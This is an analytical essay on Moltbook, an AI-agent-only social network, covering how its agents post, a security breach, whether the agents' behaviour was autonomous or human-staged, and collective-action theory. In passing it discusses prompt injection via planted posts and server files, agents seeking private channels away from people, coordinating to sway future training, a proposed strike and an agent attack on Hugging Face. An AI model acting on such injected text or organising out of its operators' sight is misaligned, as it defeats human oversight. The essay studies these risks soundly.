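# What agent-only social networks indicate about future collective action by AI agents

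## Moltbook and how agents came to post on it

Moltbook is an internet forum, laid out like Reddit, that reserves posting, commenting and voting for AI agents. People may read it. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and within days it had manifestos against humanity, a lobster-themed mock religion and talk of private languages. Some observers took this as an early sign that AI agents will act together at scale. Others thought people were staging it through their agents. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a post reaches the site, because a person can influence it at nearly every stage.

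An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. For example, it can open a web page, read it, then choose a next step and carry it out. The operator is the person or organization that sets up an agent, pays for it and can instruct it. An agent-only social network is a platform on which only agents are supposed to post, reply and vote. Chirper, a microblogging site for agents, was a forerunner of Moltbook. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that exchanges on Chirper often merely mimicked human posts.

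### OpenClaw and its text files

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The operator installs it on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw can give the model direct access to the operating system, the command line and the browser, which makes it both useful and risky. On 30 January, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) that the project had gathered over 114,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub in two months. He also admitted that he had not been brave enough to install it.

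Much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is written in plain text files. One of these, SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality, and OpenClaw adds its text to the model's input in normal sessions. OpenClaw's guide recommends that the file cover tone, opinions, humor, boundaries and bluntness. When an operator first starts an agent, the setup template has them open SOUL.md together and write down how the operator wants the agent to behave. The operator can edit the file later or ask the agent to rewrite it. Two agents on the same model can therefore sound quite different, and an agent that talks at length about its inner life may do so because of a few lines its operator wrote.

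The model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so other files serve as its memory. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the template for an agent's working rules, instructs the agent to rely on its files for continuity, including a dated note of what happened each day. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the whole set of files as a scaffold that gives a language model a lasting identity and memory.

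Operators extend an agent with skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Agents connect to Moltbook through one of these skills.

### How an agent joins

The operator first sends the agent a one-line message telling it to read the file SKILL.md on Moltbook's site and follow the instructions. The agent then registers a name and a short description of itself. Moltbook's server returns a secret key, which works as the account's password, and a link for the operator. To claim the agent and activate the account, the operator follows the link and posts a tweet containing a verification code.

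The rest of SKILL.md gives technical instructions and encourages agents to take part. Moltbook's early version explains how to post, comment, vote and create "submolts", the site's topic forums. It warns that an agent without a reminder might register and then forget to take part, and urges agents to "be the friend who shows up". A closing list of ideas includes sharing discoveries, welcoming newcomers and starting discussions about AI. A later copy, ClawHub's *moltbook*, from the public library of OpenClaw skills, also suggests that agents share something they helped their human with that day and ask for advice on a tricky problem.

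It is hard to say how much these suggestions shaped the forum. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) searched 226,938 posts from the first two weeks for wording that matched the file and found it in only 5,585 (2.46%). But the invitation to discuss AI is broad, and a search for matching phrases cannot show whether a given essay on machine consciousness was a response to it.

### One post, from timer to published text

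Suppose an operator claims an agent in late January and then goes out for the afternoon. A post can appear as follows.

1. The heartbeat fires. This is the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent so that it can check for things to do, and every few hours those things include Moltbook. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default of 30 minutes between wakings, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The operator can change the interval, confine it to certain hours, switch it off, or wake the agent at once with a command.

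2. OpenClaw sends the language model a standing prompt together with the agent's files, SOUL.md among them. The operator can rewrite the prompt and every one of the files, and also picks the model. An operator who wants to save money can have each heartbeat run without the earlier conversation, in which case the agent knows only what its files contain.

3. The prompt directs the model to a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, to which the agent added a Moltbook entry when it joined. If four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a second checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. Here the person with influence is whoever controls the server, since a change to that one file reaches every agent that downloads it. Willison pointed out the danger if the site's owner turned hostile or an intruder got in.

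4. The agent requests its feed and receives a batch of recent or popular posts. Other agents wrote them, or other people did, and any of those people may have planted text in the hope of steering the agents that read it.

5. The model chooses whether to vote, comment, write a post of its own or do nothing. Nobody outside has a direct hand in this step, although everything the model is working from arrived through the earlier ones.

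6. The agent sends the server a title, a text and the name of a submolt, along with its secret key. A person who has the key can send exactly the same request by hand, with no agent involved.

7. The server publishes the post. Since February it has usually held new posts back until the sender solves a puzzle. The site's moderators can remove a post afterwards, and an automatic filter deletes posts about cryptocurrency in submolts that have not opted in to them.

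The operator does not have to approve the text at any point in this sequence. By default, OpenClaw does not message the operator about what happened during a heartbeat, so the operator in the example might come home to find a post that no person had asked for or seen.

The operator can also skip the timer. Under the instructions in SKILL.md, "your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook", and the agent need not wait for the heartbeat. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, supposed that operators' prompts ranged from "Post about whatever you want", through a choice of topic, to finished text for the agent to post verbatim. He added that verbatim text could not account for everything, because comments arrived too quickly for people to have written them all. That seems right for most of the traffic, but it doesn't establish who was behind any particular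 post, including the few that became famous. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an agent wrote a post unprompted or its operator dictated it.

### From launch to Meta's purchase

The forum was almost empty for its first two days. Jiang and colleagues, who collected every public post up to the end of January, found only 429 when growth took off on 30 January. There were 8,000 by the end of that day and 44,411 by the end of the next. Submolts multiplied even faster at first, with 6,985 created in one hour on the evening of 30 January.

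Far more agents registered than participated. According to Li, more than 150,000 agents signed up within 72 hours of the launch, but Jiang and colleagues counted 12,684 that had created a post or a submolt by the end of 31 January. Some posted very rapidly, including one that produced a cluster of 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart. The early SKILL.md stated a limit of ten posts an hour, so the limit was either added later or not enforced.

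Schlicht had built the site by describing it to an AI assistant, and boasted that he hadn't written a line of the code. On 31 January 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as it. The security company Wiz had found the same flaw independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's web pages contained a key to its database. This is harmless if the database checks what each visitor is allowed to see, but Moltbook's did not. Wiz's researchers could read 1.5 million login keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained passwords for other services. They could also rewrite any post, and edited one to prove it. They contacted Schlicht late on 31 January, and the repairs, which took several rounds, were finished a little over three hours later.

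Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million agents, and the database also showed that they had about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio alone does not quite establish that, because it counts registrations, and a short script could register millions of agents that never post. The site's front page lent some support to this reading on 6 June, when it claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which only 206,839 had a verified owner. The 1.5 million figure is therefore almost no guide to how many agents were active. More important for what follows, Wiz also found that Moltbook had no means of telling whether an "agent" was an AI. Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

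Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours. When it came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login key, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Li later used the interruption to test which accounts depended on people.

Later in February the site introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to let machines through and keep people out. Whoever submits a post receives a short arithmetic problem about lobsters, with the words broken up by stray symbols and erratic capitals. In one example, a lobster swims at twenty meters and slows by five, so the answer is 15. The sender has five minutes to answer, and ten failures in a row lead to suspension. A language model can read such text easily, but a person can paste the puzzle into a chatbot, and an agent whose operator dictated every word of its post can solve it as readily as one acting on its own. Passing the test may therefore show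 that a language model was involved at some point, but not who decided what to write.

The ClawHub copy of SKILL.md contains other changes. It allows established agents one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day, with tighter limits in an agent's first 24 hours. Owners must now verify an email address as well as post a tweet, and they can use a page to follow their agent's activity and replace its key. The file now recommends that agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours.

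On 10 March 2026, Meta announced that it had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and the site's co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division (Sriram, 2026, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, Reuters). OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before.

Agents have kept using Moltbook since the early excitement faded. In mid-February, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reported more than two million registered agents and described the forum as having no human users in the loop, although Wiz had already shown that nobody could guarantee this. The most recent count of actual use is in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which was revised in October. It covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by roughly 185,000 active agents. That number of agents is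 much closer to the June count of agents with verified owners than to the number of registrations.

### Coordination and collective action

Coordination means that agents adjust what they do to what other agents do. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor coordinate when one steps left because the other is keeping right. Collective action is more demanding because it requires several agents to contribute to a result that none of them would reach alone, and each usually has to give something up. Neighbors who spend a Saturday stacking sandbags along a rising river are acting collectively, since no household could build the wall by itself and each would rather have had the day off.

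Agents can behave alike without responding to one another. Thousands of them might write about consciousness on the same afternoon because the same file prompted them all to discuss AI, or because they run on similar models. A post that calls on agents to unite amounts to collective action only if other agents respond by doing something they would not otherwise have done. Moltbook produced a huge amount of text in which agents appeared to organize, but people could have written any of it. What, if anything, can observers learn from such a platform about whether agents will act together later, when they remember more, need less supervision and have more resources?

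## The arguments for an early warning and for human-driven performance

In Moltbook's first days, well-informed people drew opposite conclusions from the same posts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". (Takeoff means a sudden, runaway rise in what AI can do.) On 6 February, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's article "Moltbook was peak AI theater".

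Some observers see Moltbook as an early warning because they think its agents showed a weak capacity for large-scale coordination that will grow. Others call it theater, arguing that people directed the striking behavior, or that the agents were imitating what they had read and the behavior had no consequences.

### Moltbook as an early warning

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Large numbers of agents can now read and answer one another in one lasting place.
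2. These agents can act as well as talk.
3. What one agent writes can change what many others do, faster than people can step in.
4. Agents are getting better at long plans, and people keep giving them more access.
5. So later networks of agents will coordinate on a scale that Moltbook only hinted at.

Karpathy wrote on X that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, through one shared notepad. His figure of 150,000 was for registrations, but even the 12,684 agents that Jiang and colleagues found active were a large group by earlier standards. In Smallville, a 2023 project by researchers at Stanford and Google, 25 agents played the residents of a small town.

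In *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) worried about the agents' ability to act. He pointed out that they partly control their own computers and can "build, shop and email." Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that one flawed instruction or compromised identity could spread through a swarm of agents within seconds. Kantrowitz also noted that thousands of people had connected their agents despite the risks, which he took as a sign of how readily people will hand over control.

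The argument for an early warning depends most on the claim that agents will improve, because the agents of January were bad at organizing. Scott Alexander, in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, called the site "a graveyard of abandoned projects" three days after it took off. He blamed the agents' short time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many of them, could complete about half of programming tasks that take a person four hours, and fewer of the longer ones. That horizon had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over two years. Alexander acknowledged that skill at programming may not carry over to running a strike or a religion.

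The argument for an early warning does not depend on the famous posts being genuine. Kantrowitz grants at the start of his article that Moltbook was "mostly roleplaying this time". According to Platformer, the screenshots Karpathy shared were fake, and he soon conceded that the site was a mess and that he might be overhyping what it then showed, but he stood by his concern about large networks of autonomous agents in general. Alexander judged Moltbook mostly fake but still wanted it to continue, because he thought it better to see agents misbehave while people can easily shut them down.

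Scale, tools and rapid spread are good reasons to expect accidents, but an accident need not involve any coordination. Suppose a poisoned post made ten thousand agents leak their operators' passwords. That would be a disaster, but each agent would be obeying the same text regardless of what the others did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closer to describing collective action. According to Platformer, he predicted that agents will coordinate their posts to influence later models trained on them. Each agent would then have to spend effort on a result it could barely affect alone, and the early-warning argument doesn't explain why it would.

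### Moltbook as theater

Heaven described even the posts that agents wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy", and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the passage with approval in *On Moltbook*. According to the subtitle of Heaven's article, reprinted in Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?*, the forum reveals more about the current mania for AI than about the future of agents. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 made the stronger claim that "everything about Moltbook is hype."

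According to the puppetry claim, what agents post is the work of people, because agents do only what somebody has prompted them to do. A person has to create and verify each account, and a person writes the prompt that tells the agent how to behave. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, told Heaven that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

The word "prompted" is ambiguous. If it covers the one-line message that tells an agent to join, then every later post is prompted, but this shows very little about who chose the content. If it means a specific instruction for each post, the claim is false for agents that wake on a timer and publish while their operators are out. Greyling's word "explicit" requires the second meaning, but the facts about setting up an account support only the first.

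The evidence is better for the posts that caused the alarm. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that a researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Alexander similarly found that Eudaemon_0, one of the forum's best-known agents, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and preferred an app made by its own operator. Alexander thought this looked more like too much loyalty than rebellion.

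The app now gives agents a way to talk in private, regardless of who advertised it, but its existence is not evidence that any agent wanted privacy.

There is a large middle ground between dictation and independence. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from AI, said that in some cases an AI wrote the post "but a human guided the topic". Alexander searched Twitter for operators' prompts and found four people or agents willing to discuss theirs. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". The sample is tiny, and operators who scripted their agents more closely had reason to keep quiet, but prompts like these would account for much of what appeared on the site.

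Kahn's article suggests that even if no person steered the posts, the agents may have been playing a part. His main interviewee, Dhruv Batra, had worked on a 2017 experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to stick to English, and they drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish but worked. The researchers adjusted the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear.

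Those bots developed a private language because it helped them get what their training rewarded. Kahn argues that agents on Moltbook, by contrast, ask for private channels because their models were trained on a great deal of science fiction about scheming machines and many messages in which people suggest moving to a private chat. The training data probably also included coverage of the 2017 experiment, which led Batra to call the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Once one agent posts something like this, the post becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it and prompts similar posts. Willison, in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, likewise recalls enjoying how the bots coaxed one another into talking like the machines in classic science fiction.

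This is a plausible account of the manifestos, but Kahn draws the contrast with 2017 too sharply. He says reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) played only a tiny part in making these models, but by 2026 developers relied on it heavily to teach them coding and tool use. He also correctly points out that a model on Moltbook no longer learns, because its internal connections are fixed, but an agent also has files that can change.

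Alexander describes a likely case of one agent lastingly changing another's behavior. An agent called AI-Noon, whose operator used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, began writing like a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 picked up from it the distinction between ikhlas (sincerity) and riya (doing good for show) and then brought it up everywhere. Alexander guessed that the messaging app was keeping the idea permanently in Eudaemon_0's input, which would make the change lasting even though the model stayed the same. The effect was comic, and Alexander knew of no other agent that had changed another in this way.

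### Human direction and role-play are separate claims

"Theater" can mean that people directed the posts or that the agents were only role-playing, and either can be true without the other. The table gives an example of each combination. Three are based on what Alexander saw and his guesses about who was behind it, and the fourth, the day of rest, is his hypothetical.

| | The words have no later effect | The words guide later action |
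|---|---|---|
| **A person directed the post** | An operator has an agent talk like a pirate | An agent offers others a dollar to promote its operator's product, and one does the job |
| **The agent chose the post** | An agent announces a religion and forgets about it | An agent that preaches a day of rest stops using its tools on that day, in its ordinary work too |

The text of a post does not show whether a person directed it, so investigators need evidence about its origin, such as the operator's prompt, the agent's log, the account's records or the time it was posted. Li's test, which used Moltbook's 44-hour outage, relied on this kind of evidence.

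Alexander suggested distinguishing role-play from real behaviour by asking whether a post has real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, for example, the test is whether it is really working on one and whether it avoids such projects when it next has a choice. An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed a strike for 1 March, in which agents would switch to freely available models for 24 hours, and two others had offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would move him towards thinking of Moltbook as real, but he doubted that agents with a four-hour horizon could organize anything a month ahead.

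Alexander also explained why role-play is not always harmless. In his example, a man at a Renaissance fair plays a barbarian warlord by doing, at each moment, what a real barbarian would do. If he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, it no longer matters that he was acting. Kahn likewise concedes that for agents with access to real tools, the difference between imitating a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot". By this test, whether a performance is harmless depends on its consequences, not on the agent's state of mind. In February, Alexander judged that the agents playing such roles on Moltbook couldn't raise a horde.

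Even firm answers to both questions would not show what agents could do with a real goal. If operators directed every post, Moltbook would show that agents readily carry out a person's plan, which is not reassuring when one owner may have dozens of agents. If the agents were role-playing, they had no goal that required anyone else's help, so their posts are little evidence of whether they could work together to achieve one. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, by contrast, were working on a task and had something to gain from one another.

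### Why agents with a common aim might still do nothing

A large group of agents might share an aim and still not act on it. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* that in a large group of rational, self-interested people who would each gain if all contributed, nobody will contribute unless something forces them to or rewards them separately for doing so.

In its simplest form the argument compares two numbers. Let *B* be the total benefit that one agent's contribution produces, shared equally among *n* agents, and let *c* be what the contribution costs that agent. The agent receives only its own share, so if it is self-interested it contributes only when

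*B/n* > *c*.

The group as a whole gains whenever *B* > *c*. When *B* is also smaller than *n* times *c*, everyone would be better off if all contributed, but no one has a reason to.

For example, suppose an agent can do two minutes of work that adds 100 minutes of computing time to a pool shared equally by its group. In a group of 10, it gets back 10 minutes, so it contributes. In a group of 50, it gets back the two minutes it spent, so it gains nothing by contributing. In a group of 1,000, it gets back only six seconds, so it declines. If all 1,000 agents contributed, each would receive 100 minutes for two minutes of work, a net gain of 98. But an agent that held back while the other 999 contributed would receive 99.9 minutes without doing any work. Such an agent is called a free rider, and every agent in the group has the same incentive to become one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's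 *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. It quotes David Hume's version from around 1740, in which two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Larger groups do not always do worse. In the example, each agent gets less computing time as more agents share it, but a warning about a malicious skill is as useful to the thousandth reader as to the first. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell argue that when a common good takes hardly more effort or money to provide for many people than for a few, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few members who care enough to do the work for everyone. Much of what agents might want from one another, such as working code or information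 about a test, is this kind of good.

Olson's exceptions for separate payments and force also matter here. The dollar for promoting a product is a separate payment, and it got at least one agent to act. An operator's order has the same effect as force. Someone who runs 1,000 agents and collects the whole benefit compares *B* with *c* and can tell all of them to contribute. Human direction may make a Moltbook manifesto less interesting, but it also removes the main obstacle to large-scale action.

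### Copies of one model

Olson's condition assumes that each member decides independently of the others. That assumption is doubtful for agents that run on the same model. If 1,000 exact copies face the same choice with the same information and reason in the same way, they will all contribute or all decline. Each copy then gains 98 minutes if they all contribute and nothing if they all decline, so contributing looks like the obvious choice.

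This matters even if the copies are not exact. Let *q* be the amount by which an agent's decision to contribute raises its estimate of the probability that each other agent contributes. Its expected return is then *B/n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*q*). With the numbers above, this exceeds the two minutes that contributing takes once *q* is above roughly 0.019. An increase of two percentage points would therefore be enough to reverse Olson's result.

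Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason this way. Its choice to contribute is evidence that the others will too, but doesn't cause them to. An agent that counts only the effects it causes still expects six seconds of benefit for two minutes of work, so it declines, and all its copies decline for the same reason. Similarity therefore makes agents more likely to act alike, whether they all contribute or all decline.

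Sharing a goal removes the free-rider problem more thoroughly than thinking alike does. Agents that all want the pool to be as large as possible, and do not care who fills it, each compare the full 100 minutes with the two minutes they would spend, so they have nothing to gain from free riding. How far real agents share goals or think alike is an empirical question. Those on Moltbook often run on the same few models, but they have different personality files, notes and operators, and a model picks its words partly at random. Many may not weigh pros and cons at all, and may just do what the text in front of them suggests.

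### Thresholds

The comparison of *B/n* with *c* treats all members of a group as alike and gives each a single decision. Real participants differ, and they watch one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) accounted for both facts by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

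Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, whose thresholds for rioting run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. Although the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

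In general, let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The sharp jump can also occur when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When they lie close to the average, only a handful of people riot. As he increased the standard deviation and kept the average fixed, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

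Chance can have the same effect. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large city where thresholds are evenly spread, about half will produce no rioters or only one, even though the city as a whole has the mix of thresholds needed for a full riot. Two platforms with very similar agents could therefore have very different histories, and neither history would reliably show what the agents are like.

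A population in which nobody is acting may thus be close to mass action or far from it. Suppose one group has 99 agents with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and another has 99 agents that all have a threshold of 60. At first, nobody acts in either group. If one agent that acts regardless is added to each, everyone in the first group joins in, but nobody in the second does. An observer who had watched both groups for a year beforehand could not have told them apart.

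Copies of one model are an extreme case because their thresholds may be nearly the same. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko describe a group of eager people who each need to see only one other person act. No one goes first, so they all wait forever. Macy and Evtushenko then let people sometimes act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it is, with these errors most common near the threshold. In the less noisy of their two main settings, each member of such a group of 100 has a 45% chance of acting in the first round, so the waiting ends almost at once. Since language models choose their words partly at random, this version probably suits agents better than the original.

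A person can also start the action. One operator who orders an agent to begin, or one planted post that other agents take as a sign that somebody has begun, has the same effect as the member with threshold 0. Thousands of agents could then join for reasons of their own, even though a human caused the first act.

This model assumes that everyone can see how many have joined, but an agent that visits Moltbook every few hours and reads one batch of posts sees only a small part of the activity. An agent's threshold also depends on the act. Writing a post in favor of a strike takes an agent almost no effort, so its threshold for that may be zero, even if its threshold for dropping its operator's work is 90 or it would never do so. A forum full of calls to strike therefore shows that agents readily write such calls, but it is weak evidence of how many others would have to walk out before the next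 one did.

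## Timing and account evidence on who was behind the posts

Posting times may help to show which Moltbook posts were written at a person's request. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li looked for signs of human direction in 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from the site's launch to 10 February 2026. An agent acting on its own posts when its heartbeat wakes it, so its posts should be evenly spaced. The spacing should be less even when a person prompts the agent, because they can do so at any time. Li concluded from the timing that people had started most of the themes that made Moltbook famous.

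### How the measure works

For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between successive posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The CoV has no units, so it can be used to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts once a day.

Suppose an agent's posts come 4, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours apart. The mean gap is 4.05 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.11 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.03. If the gaps are 0.5, 1, 9, 0.5 and 14 hours, the mean is 5 hours, the standard deviation is about 5.5 hours, and the CoV is about 1.1. The first agent seems to be on a timer. The second looks more like an agent prompted by a person who posts three times in an evening, goes to bed and returns in the morning.

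Li ignored comments, because an agent may reply immediately when another mentions it, and discarded gaps of under a second between posts as duplicates. Li also excluded authors with fewer than five posts, which left 9,838 authors.

| CoV | Class | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
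| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). These percentages exclude the 46,094 agents that posted fewer than five times. The human-influenced group is about a tenth of all agents that posted.

These figures, from the version of 12 February, depend a good deal on the counting method. Li's first version, dated five days earlier, reported 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and the exclusion of comments. The minimum number of posts also rose from three to five, which would shift the percentages in the same direction because three posts have only two gaps between them, and two gaps cannot give a CoV above about 1.4, however uneven they are.

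### Why an autonomous agent can post irregularly

A heartbeat gives an agent the chance to post, and the agent may decline. Suppose it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

CoV = √(1 − *p*).

The CoV does not depend on the time between heartbeats. It is below 0.5 only when *p* is above 0.75, so a fully autonomous agent that posts in fewer than three quarters of its cycles falls outside the autonomous class. An agent that posts in half of its cycles has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts in a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95, so Li would classify both as mixed.

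Skipped heartbeats alone never push the CoV above 1, so they can't account for the human-influenced class, but interruptions can. An agent that posted every four hours for the fourteen days, except during a single 44-hour outage, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of 1.02. An agent with the same outage but only 18 of the four-hour gaps would have a CoV of 1.46. Li describes removing duplicates but doesn't mention removing the outage. If that gap stayed in the data, any agent on a four-hour timer that posted before and after the outage was likely to count as human-influenced.

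The site also changed its instructions partway through. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's files and dated the switch from four-hour to 30-minute visits to 5 February. An agent that posted on every visit for 40 hours under each schedule would have a CoV of about 1.24 just from following the instructions.

Li's results for shorter periods fit this explanation. In windows of about three days, 47.9% of authors counted as autonomous just after the restart and 39.3% in the following days, compared with 15.3% over the full period. The result for 30 January to 2 February, when only 9.2% counted as autonomous, fits less well. Short windows also tend to produce low scores anyway because they contain fewer posts.

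Some agents act at irregular intervals even though they are plainly automated. Among the 100 busiest agents still active in early March, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 99 with a CoV of 0.7 or more, and their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, so they do not repeat Li's test exactly, but they show that software often works in bursts. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists more everyday causes of uneven timing. A mention can wake an agent early, a rate limit can hold it back, and its operator can close the laptop or run out of credit with the model's provider. Lewis concludes that regular timing can be conclusive, but irregular timing is only evidence.

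That cutoff is too lenient when an agent has posted only a few times. Someone who posts five times at completely random moments has between a one-in-eight and a one-in-five chance of a CoV below 0.5, depending on the standard deviation formula used. Some of the 1,510 authors Li classified as autonomous may therefore have met the cutoff by chance. A week of posts on the exact half-hour would be much stronger evidence of autonomous posting.

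Even perfect timing data would show only what triggered a post. An operator can write in SOUL.md that the agent must preach revolution, then let the heartbeat trigger every post, and Li's method will classify the agent as autonomous. Another can type "post whatever you like" at odd hours, and the agent will look human-influenced even though it chooses every word. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook, waking them every 20 minutes to follow a seven-step checklist, which directed what they did without disturbing their timing. Failed sessions were restarted by hand, which disturbed the timing but left the instructions unchanged.

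### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li could not check the method against posts known to be directed or undirected, so the first version relied on other evidence. Agents with very irregular timing were more likely than those with very regular timing to belong to X accounts with no followers (28.5% against 18.3%), and their posts had more signs of promotion or assigned tasks. Li argued that if timing reflected only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles."

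With the larger dataset, Li found no significant association between timing and either content or ownership. Both associations were 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li now says that the three clues pick up different kinds of human influence. That may be right, since an operator can schedule advertisements, and the new content check used crude keyword matching that could easily have missed a real link. But Li treated agreement among the clues as confirmation one week and their independence as informative the next, which gives little reason to trust the timing classes. Li accepts that the main support has to come from the shutdown.

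Login keys were reset on 3 February, and Li reasoned that agents that people were actively using would return at a different time from those running on their own. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the reset were irregular, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. On this reading, human-operated agents came back first because their operators were paying attention.

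Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the share of autonomous authors jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart and gives the opposite explanation, that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. The two percentages could both be correct, since one covers six hours and the other about three days, but the explanations contradict each other. The key reset implies that agents on a timer did need their operators to restore them. Li treats both orders of return as confirmation of the method, which makes the shutdown a weak test of it.

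The comparison of 87.7% with 36.9% is also out of date. It appears unchanged in both versions, although the overall share of irregular authors had meanwhile risen to 54.8%. More seriously, the outage may have created the pattern. Authors who posted before the shutdown and again just after it have a very long gap on record, unlike those who quit before it or joined after it. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than everyone else even if all of them ran on timers. A fairer test would classify agents only by their posts before the shutdown, then see who came back first.

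The length of the outage is uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. The stated length of 44 hours fits a start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction. The site may not have been fully closed, since Li also records 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February and Lewis quotes a post from that day. Li wrote the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

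Agents that kept nearly constant intervals over many posts almost certainly ran on a schedule, so a person did not have to start each of those posts. But the headline figures of 15.3% and 54.8% are not estimates of how many agents acted on their own and how many had a person directing them, respectively.

### Tracing six themes to their first posts

Li also tried to find out who started six themes that had drawn attention. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, took the earliest match as the origin, and checked the timing of its author's posts. Li then compared the theme's share of posts before the shutdown and after the restart.

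| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
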